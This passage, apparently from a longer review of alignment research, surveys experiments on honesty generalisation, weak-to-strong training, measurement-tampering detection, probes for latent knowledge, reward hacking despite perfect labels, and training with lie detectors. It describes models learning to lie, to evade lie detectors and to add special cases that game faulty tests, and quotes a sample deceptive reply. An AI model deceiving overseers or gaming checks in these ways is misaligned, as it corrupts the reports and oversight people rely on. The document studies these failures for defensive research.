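In July 2021, Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposed a test of honesty that researchers could run on models they already had. He imagines a model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has no large collection of translations to learn from. Developers train it to answer questions in English about the grammar and word meanings of French sentences, because they can check those answers in a textbook or dictionary. They leave out questions about tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad. The model already uses tone to predict which words come next, so it has that information. The test measures whether the model will report it without being trained on questions about tone.

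Bilingual speakers grade the answers about tone. Because some categories are harder than others, Christiano recommends comparing two models on the same category, one that was trained on it and one that wasn't.

He guessed that this version would fail, but would be more likely to work if developers also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. Somebody who speaks no French can still see that a definition of "en colère" doesn't answer the question "is the author angry or sad?" Penalising such answers leaves only models that tell the truth and models that make things up convincingly. Training on honest answers about grammar and word meanings might then favour the truthful ones. But it might just produce better fabrications, so the test still needs bilingual graders.

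Christiano wanted only three to five categories, because he expected the real problem to consist of a few large jumps. He divides questions into four levels:

1. questions that people can answer quickly;
2. questions that people can answer with careful thought;
3. questions that careful people get wrong, although a really thorough analysis can catch the mistake;
4. questions that people never get right.

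Developers can produce correct labels for the first three levels but have to rely on generalisation for the fourth. The viewer can label the 98,000 clips without a screen well enough, but the 2,000 clips with a screen need the panel. Clips with falsified cameras and logs belong to the fourth level, where developers have no corrections.

A good result on the translation test might not carry over to questions that no human can answer. Text on the internet includes many honest answers to questions about French and few convincing fabrications, so pretraining may already favour honesty on translation, but it can't do so on those questions. Christiano suggested testing a model that plays the strategy game StarCraft but has read nothing about it. He put the chance of a strong positive result on translation at about 50%. He didn't expect models like GPT-3 to start telling people what they want to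 hear, so he thought a failure would probably have a more mundane cause.

To test auditing directly, researchers would keep the task fixed and vary the number or kind of errors they correct. Mallen and Belrose varied the number of expensive labels, but measured only average accuracy. Most other experiments provide only indirect evidence about auditing, because they study what a model learns from uncorrected labels.

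### Students that outperform their teachers

If a strong model trains only on a weaker model's labels, it might copy the weaker model, including its mistakes. Researchers still disagree about how far this happens. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that training directly on weaker models pulls the strong model down towards their level and damages abilities it already had. Its method takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the strong model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), by contrast, tries to explain why strong models often outperform their weaker teachers.

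That observation comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study by OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

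where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes more than 40% from teachers closer to their own size. Results were worst for reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there and almost never more than 20%. Flattery also enters training through preference labels, so the language-task results may be too optimistic a guide to that problem.

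The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that always gave the correct answer would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right (98% of the time for the clips). Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to learn the teacher's errors, even before it had seen all the data once.

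If the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop training, students would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks than they had at the end of training. Burns and colleagues don't count this as a valid method, because their setup assumes that nobody has the correct answers. Developers with an audit do have some, so they could watch the model's accuracy on a random sample of panel labels and stop when it starts to fall. For a rare error like the viewer's, they would have to track the screen clips separately.

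Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, although they have more capacity to copy them. This seems to count against the idea that capable models will tend to imitate their labellers. But Burns and colleagues warn that their students may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small language model, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well. Christiano's argument about description length is about models that represent human behaviour well.

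Christiano's worry about pretraining also applies to these experiments, because their models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks. A smaller experiment with images avoids this problem because the student network had learned from photographs without any labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A simple classifier trained on the student's internal representations reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels. This recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on correct labels.

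### Why students don't simply copy

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists three advantages that theorists have given the student to explain its gains: more capacity than the teacher, stronger regularisation, or stopping before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. Another line of theory relates the gain to disagreement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the inequality as

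student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels and ε is a residual. A perfect imitator has a misfit of zero, so the inequality promises it no improvement. Disagreement alone isn't enough either, because ε can be as large as the misfit if the student departs from the teacher in the wrong places. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), an earlier theory establishes a gain when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes.

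The student also has to know something that the teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies how a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher that is only 70% accurate, and examines whether the gain comes from each model knowing things the other doesn't. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly stresses the need to check whether the strong model knows the correct answer before trying to improve the weak labels.

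The screen clips meet only one of these conditions. A capable model may well have learned more than the viewer knows, but the mistaken rule "screen up, object present" is extremely easy to fit.

Burns and colleagues tried to make students rely more on their own knowledge by changing the training target to

(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer,

with the student's answer rounded to a definite yes or no. For the largest students α rose to 0.75. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

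On a screen clip, the viewer's label sets the target for "no" to 0. If the student already favours "no", the mixture raises that target to 0.75 and training moves the student towards the right answer. If it favours "yes", both parts of the target are "yes" and training reinforces the error. The weight α grows from zero over the first fifth of training. During that time, the student learns almost entirely from the viewer's labels and may pick up his pattern. A few corrected screen clips might therefore help more early in training than later, although Burns and colleagues didn't test this.

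### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Some experiments vary the kind of error directly. In one, Burns and colleagues let the teachers use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of their predictions. The student was then little more accurate than its teacher. When they instead trained the student on correct labels with a random selection flipped to match the teacher's accuracy, the student was substantially more accurate than the labels.

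They also created labels that were wrong on the longest questions, again with as many errors as a real teacher made. Students learned this rule much faster than they learned a real teacher's mistakes. Errors that follow an easily described pattern, like the viewer's, are therefore among the worst kinds.

In the most extreme version, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same sentence with "incorrect". Students then recovered only 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6% with the mixed target, compared with around 20% and 80% on the original tasks. The setup resembles preference labels that reward agreement with the user. The results also suggest that the larger students' resistance to copying depended on how hard their teachers were to predict.

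*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) comes closer to varying the corrections. It compares training on all of a weak model's solutions to mathematical problems with training only on those whose final answer was correct:

| Weak model | All solutions | Correct final answers only | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.4% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 29.0% | 46.4% | 42.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 67.6% | 66.0% |

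Removing the wrong answers raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points. The paper's own method, designed for use without an answer key, achieved most of that gain. However, the filter discards errors without replacing them, and removes either all or none.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) varies the faults in an automatic checker rather than in a fixed set of labels. A model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible, and was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from the checker. With an exact checker, its score on new problems rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One degraded checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, and the model trained with it learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, in one case citing eight when three were enough. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a check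 on word count would have missed the padding.

Another checker rewarded only the outcome. It gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714. A different kind of fault did no harm. As with the flipped labels, the harm depended on which mistakes the checker made, and the degraded checkers' own scores showed none of the damage.

These experiments compare one whole set of labels or rewards with another. The argument about learned exceptions calls for a different comparison, in which developers correct some kinds of error and then test the model on the kinds they left uncorrected.

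### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could avoid wrong labels by training only on questions that people find easy. This resembles Christiano's test, but splits questions by difficulty instead of subject. Burns and colleagues tried it on chess puzzles, which have ratings based on how often human players solve them. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a limit, which they varied between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000.

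Training on easy puzzles improved average performance, and the benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, the models did about as well as before this training or slightly worse. Labelling errors can't explain this, because every label was correct. The result also doesn't show that the models had started to imitate anyone, since they may have been unable to solve the hard puzzles or may have learned habits that work only on easy ones.

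On language tasks, the researchers defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. They kept the number of training examples constant and found that including harder examples generally improved accuracy, although large models trained on easy examples often did well too. Training only on examples that the cheap process labels correctly can therefore lower accuracy by leaving out harder ones, even if the selection is perfect. A model can learn things from expensive labels on hard questions that it doesn't learn from a larger number of correct labels on easy ones.

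### Measurements that someone has faked

At Christiano's fourth level, even the expensive process approves wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers whether developers could detect such answers from the training run itself. (In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers.) The paper assumes that developers have a record of every prompt, response, verdict and parameter. Suppose two different accounts of which approved answers are correct both fit the program's verdicts. Training uses only the verdicts, so the record is the same under both accounts, and developers can't determine from it alone which account is true. They need either outside information, such as an audit by a better process, or an assumption about what the model knows.

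*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something has happened. The measurements are always right in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they can all be positive when the true answer is "no". The detector gets the trusted examples and has to separate the fake positives from the real ones without seeing any true answers for the untrusted part.

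One dataset consists of short programs in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault. Three measurements test for something shiny, something hard and something whose printed description includes "Diamond". In one fake, the robber takes the diamond, but all three tests still pass because a hard rock is left behind and other code has altered the other two tests. Another dataset contains programs that pass their tests but are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

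The training data for the diamond task contained 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40% were real positives and 10% were fakes, so one in five apparent successes was false. A learner can fit all the trusted examples either by tracking the diamond or by predicting the measurements, much as the two outputs in Christiano's method could agree on the small dataset.

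When somebody fakes only some of the measurements, the rest disagree with them. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these disagreements from the model's internal state, then applied it to examples where all the measurements were positive. In effect, they used a difference classifier to look for shared errors. It did better than the simple baselines on the diamond task, on stories about a company's profits and on a task about properties of texts. It also remained accurate when they varied the proportion of fakes in the diamond data. If failed attempts at deception leave traces like those of successful ones, the disagreements that an audit finds might help locate errors that it can't find directly.

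However, no technique did much better than the baselines on the incorrect programs. On the stories, some detectors trained on trusted examples rated fakes as more genuine than the real positives. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that the best techniques for the diamond task did not come close to a classifier trained on true answers, but in their summary table they report the opposite. They varied the number of faked measurements but not the number of corrections, so the benchmark is indirect evidence about auditing.

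### Correct information behind wrong answers

A model that learns to repeat a labeller's mistakes may still represent the correct answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to be right in one context and wrong in another. The training labels were correct when a question contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, Bob's labels accepted a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks.

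They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained to predict the correct answers to Alice's questions usually still gave correct answers to Bob's, even though the model's own output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts.

In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and had to answer Bob's hard ones. The area under the curve, the measure used earlier for eye scans, was 0.79 for the best method, 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for those with full access to correct labels. The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between the other two. Information in the middle layers was the most reliable. In later layers, probes sometimes reproduced the wrong output, so a developer who chose the wrong layer could end up with a probe that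 also imitates the labeller.

The wording of the questions also mattered. On one model, Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap recovered across all the methods tested fell from 63% to 41% when questions came in a mixture of styles. Ending every question in the same way raised it to 61%. Mallen and colleagues also trained detectors on Alice's easy questions alone to recognise when a model was processing a question unusually. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an area under the curve of 0.95, averaged over tasks.

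Alice's and Bob's questions resemble a dataset that developers have corrected in one recognisable situation and left uncorrected in another. The models learned both parts, as a model would if it treated audited clips as an exception. This shows that such models are possible, but it doesn't test whether corrections spread, because training explicitly rewarded the wrong answers for Bob. To test that, researchers could leave out Bob's labels, or correct a growing share of them, and see when the model's output changed.

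Encouragingly, the probes needed only correct labels on easy questions to find much of the correct information, even when the models' outputs were wrong. But the models had trained on correct answers in Alice's context, which may have made that information easier to find than it would be in a model whose labellers had all been wrong.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong habit

A learner can also go wrong by failing to learn enough from correct labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reward models trained on preferences that followed a known true reward. Picking the reply with the highest predicted reward from larger and larger batches could lower the true reward, even when the training labels contained no noise. Noise and smaller training sets both made the effect worse.

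Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a stranger effect. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, the model has to add a special case that returns the wrong answer for one input, which the researchers counted as a hack. They

1. instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, which produced hacks 28% of the time;
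2. sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any hacks that remained;
3. deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on the honest solutions.

The final dataset had only 146 examples. A language model screened them for hacks, and Azarbal read many herself and removed two or three that it had missed. On new problems of the same type, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell.

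The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect tests and then wrote a correct function. Training on that example teaches the model to write the correct function, but also to think about workarounds when nobody has mentioned them.

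Part of the effect might come from subtler traces that only a closely related model would pick up. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates. But in every model the rate ended up higher than after training with the original instruction, so such traces can't explain the whole effect. A commenter suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, which would isolate the cause better, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and say it is almost certainly not why current leading models hack.

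The experiment suggests that auditing only the final answer may not be enough when the training example contains more than the answer. The clips avoid this problem because their labels are just "yes" or "no". But suppose a language model writes an explanation for each clip, and on a screen clip it writes "the viewer would probably say yes, but the reflection shows that the object has gone, so no". The panel would approve the answer, but a learner trained on the whole text would be rewarded both for the correct answer and for predicting what the viewer would say. In terms of description length, the explanation has to be encoded too, and a model that habitually predicts what the labeller would say can encode it in fewer bits.

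Developers could have the panel also check the reasoning, or train only on the answers. They could also control the conditions under which a model writes its training examples. Azarbal and others later reversed the original procedure. They generated answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers under instructions that are more tolerant of it. They wanted the model to keep the better behaviour when the instructions no longer ask for it.

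## Letting a lie detector decide which answers get the expensive label

A language model that trains on preferences writes new answers throughout training, so its errors can shift in response to the audit, whereas the 100,000 clips stay the same however the learner changes. Two studies from FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, examine auditing under these conditions and come closest so far to testing the whole procedure. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) lets a lie detector choose which answers get the expensive label. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with much larger models and less convenient data.

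Checking for lies is expensive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the first study, Cundy says a detailed review of one coding transcript could cost thousands of dollars. A labeller who can't check the work may also prefer a lie to an honest answer, because the model can claim to have solved a problem that it can't solve.

### The pipeline

In the method, which Cundy and Gleave call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), the developers

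1. have the expensive labeller mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and train a lie detector on them;
2. run the detector on every answer in a much larger collection;
3. send the answers it flags to the expensive labeller and the rest to a cheap one;
4. turn the verdicts into preferences between pairs of answers, and train the model on those.

The detector is a probe on the model's activations at the end of an answer. It serves as a difference classifier because the two labellers disagree when the answer is a lie. It affects training only through the labels and is not part of the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues say this makes the model less likely to learn activations that evade the detector.

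Cundy and Gleave had language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. In each one, an assistant receives background facts, at least one of them sensitive, and a question that touches on a sensitive fact. Each conversation comes with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to under-age users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that there was one and mentions that usage is up 12%. A reply counts as deceptive if the earlier text directly contradicts it, so recognising a lie requires no outside knowledge.

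Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to train the detector, 5% for the final test and 90% for preference training. They could vary the detector's *catch rate*, the share of lies it flags, by moving its threshold. To catch over 99% of the lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of the truthful replies.

A fixed rule stood in for the labellers. It gave a truthful reply a score of 1, a lie that the detector missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1. The truthful reply then won the comparison with probability

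exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d)),

where R_t and R_d are the scores of the truthful and deceptive replies. A missed lie therefore beat the truth about 73% of the time, and a caught lie about 12% of the time.

### What a lie is worth

If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, the average score of a lie is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t.

At a catch rate of 80%, the expected reward for lying is −0.4, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The two are equal when t is one third, so any detector that catches more than a third of lies should make honesty the better policy. But in the experiments, some models became overwhelmingly deceptive at catch rates as high as 60 to 75%.

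The formula assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch every lie. Suppose that 75 of every 100 lies are obvious and the detector catches all of them, but it catches only five of the 25 subtle ones. The overall catch rate is still 80% and the average score is still −0.4. But the detector catches only 20% of subtle lies, so their average score is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and a model that tells only subtle lies scores higher than an honest one.

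This could not happen with a fixed collection. The difference classifier for the clips missed 100 of the viewer's 2,000 errors, perhaps all in dark rooms, and that number stays at 100 however the developers train on those clips. But if thieves found out which removals went unnoticed and began to turn the lights off every time, the classifier would miss every new error, and its 95% catch rate would apply only to the old clips.

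In SOLiD, the labellers and the detector assess only the original replies. A reward model learns from their preferences and then scores the new answers, so the trained model can exploit the detector's weaknesses only as far as the reward model has learned them. This is one reason a high catch rate helps. Of the 58,500 lies in the preference data, a detector with a 57% catch rate misses about 25,000, while one with a 95% catch rate misses about 2,900, which leaves the reward model far fewer examples of successful lies to learn from.

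Cundy and Gleave also tried a stronger reward model, trained directly on the scores instead of the noisier preferences. It identified about 55% of the lies the detector missed when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Over the same range, the share of deceptive answers from the trained model fell from about 90% to about 25%. They doubt that the reward model's lower recognition rate alone can explain so large a drop. Training with this reward model produced honest models only at catch rates above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one, so a stronger reward model may require a detector that catches more lies.

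### What decided between honesty and evasion

The outcome depended on how much the model explored during training, how many lies the detector caught, and how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

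Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods that differ in exploration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on existing pairs of replies, making the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. The model writes no replies during training, so it gets no feedback on its own lies. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If one of the eight is a lie that the reward model scores highly, the model will tell more lies like it.

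| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Deceptive answers on 100 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before training, the model gave deceptive answers to about 22% of prompts, often where the background text described somebody forcing the assistant to lie. With GRPO, the deception rate rose sharply to over 85% once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates. But DPO usually gives worse results in other respects than methods in which the model generates its own answers.

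The last factor was KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the starting model's probability. Training maximises the average of

reward − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model tells a particular lie 1% of the time and the trained model tells it 50% of the time, the logarithm is ln 50, or about 3.9. At β = 0.1, the penalty of 0.39 cancels nearly all of the advantage that a lie worth 1.4 has over the truth. At β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.04, so the lie keeps most of its advantage.

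The experiments showed the same pattern. With a catch rate of about 70%, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. With a catch rate of about 90%, β made much less difference. The penalty can preserve honesty only if the starting model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also question whether the penalty would be practical at the largest scale, because developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β.

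In the bad cases, the models had learned to evade the detector while remaining deceptive. Almost all of their answers scored below the threshold used in labelling. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some lies but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, a training method with little exploration, and a strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling process to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

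### Larger models

Larger models could make SOLiD work better or worse. Their activations separate lies from truthful answers more cleanly, which helps the detector, but their reward models may also learn the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a method similar to GRPO and adjusted β during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point, a KL divergence of 0.15. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. For Llama, this downward trend was robust at catch rates of 80% and above.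 At lower catch rates it was only marginally significant and depended on a single training run of the largest model. The Qwen results were similar but noisier.

The 34% is not directly comparable with the 99% catch rate. To put all the trained models on one scale, the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the detector scored it above 99.9%, whatever threshold they had used during labelling. The catch rate also refers to lies in DolusChat, while the 34% refers to answers that the trained model wrote itself.

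Larger models also lied less before training. The smallest gave deceptive answers to around 80% of prompts, and the largest to fewer than 20%. In a statistical analysis of the final results, the starting model's dishonesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had effects of similar size in most conditions. At catch rates up to 80%, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, but larger starting models were honest enough to offset this. The trend is therefore encouraging for the procedure as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the audit itself works better on large models.

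The judge's instructions also changed between the two studies. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter ones, which count misleading omissions as deception too. Of 200 answers from one of their 8-billion-parameter models, trained with a catch rate of 70%, 57.5% were labelled deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person reviewed the 33 answers with conflicting labels, without seeing either label, and agreed with the new instructions on 28. The deception rates in the first study are therefore probably too low, and the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

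### Unfamiliar data and false alarms

A detector can save a lot of expensive labelling if lies are rare. In a case that Cundy and Gleave consider, 12,000 of 120,000 answers are lies. Finding 300 lies to train a rough detector takes about 3,000 expensive labels. If the detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers, it sends 9,600 lies and 5,400 honest answers to the expensive labeller, for a total of 18,000 labels including the first 3,000. Labelling 18,000 answers at random would reach only 15% of the lies, and a lie would then score 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average, more than the truth. With the detector, a lie scores −0.4 on average, provided that the model doesn't learn to evade the detector.

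These savings depend on a low false-alarm rate, which is hard to maintain when the detector is used on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two other datasets and used them on DolusChat. The datasets were MASK, about 1,000 examples in which a prompt pressures the assistant to lie, and TrueFalseFacts, 612 simple statements. Models trained using these detectors were about as honest as before, but false alarms rose. At a 90% catch rate, the original detector flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors from the other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and those trained on MASK flagged between 43% and 67% for Qwen. In the example with 108,000 honest answers, a 43% false-alarm rate would send more than 46,000 of them to the expensive labeller.

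The detector's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. Other language models had written the replies in DolusChat, so the researchers made a second version with replies from the model they were training. When set to catch a high share of lies, a detector trained on the original replies flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful replies. Training the detector on the model's own replies reduced the problem. The researchers recommend matching the detector's training data to the data developers will use it on, which requires new expensive labels whenever that data changes substantially.

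### Rejecting flagged answers

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, stops using the expensive labeller once the detector is trained and scores every flagged answer −1, even if it is truthful. With 120,000 answers, half of them lies, and a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers, this saves 48,600 expensive labels. The two versions differ only in how they treat truthful answers that are flagged, so they should be nearly equivalent if the detector is accurate.

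In the first study, SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest models at catch rates of 80 to 90%, but at 95% one trained model lied much more often. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model may have learned what triggers the detector from truthful answers that were penalised. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this increase. In their tests, both versions left roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception at catch rates of 90% and above, even when the detector, trained on MASK, flagged about half of the honest answers.

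That is surprising, because when the detector flags both replies in a pair, both score −1 and the preference between them is random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the most clearly honest answers may still earn higher rewards than borderline ones, but they didn't test this. In a summary of the study, they still warn that false alarms could make the cheaper version perform worse. Developers who use it also lose the expensive labeller's verdicts on flagged answers, which would show when the detector had begun to fail.

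### What is artificial about the setup

The expensive labeller in these studies is a formula that is always right about which reply is true, unlike a real labeller. The studies can therefore show that a model stopped telling the kind of lies that labellers can recognise, but they cannot show whether it became honest or learned to imitate the expensive labeller.

The cheap labeller is just as simple. It prefers undetected lies at a fixed rate and doesn't judge which of two honest answers is more useful. Cundy and Gleave point out that this leaves out the main reason for having cheap labels, since without differences in quality developers could train on a small number of expensive labels alone. Every comparison also pairs a truthful reply with a deceptive one, and the two replies can go to different labellers. In practice, one labeller usually compares two replies that may both be honest.

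The lies are unusually easy to check because the prompt contains the facts. A monitor that only read the conversation could spot many of them and would probably do better than a probe. Probes should be more useful when the text doesn't contain the relevant information, but neither study tested that. Hollinsworth and colleagues also did not test reasoning models or measure whether the training harmed other abilities.

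Models instructed to lie wrote most of the lies used to train and test the detectors. When Hollinsworth and colleagues generated replies from their own models, a few were deceptive without any such instruction. The detector caught only 9% of these spontaneous lies for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one, although it separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly. The spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact nearly as plainly as the truthful version did, so the judge may have been too strict in calling them lies. But developers most need to catch spontaneous lies, and the catch rate for instructed lies may be a poor guide to how many of those a detector will catch.
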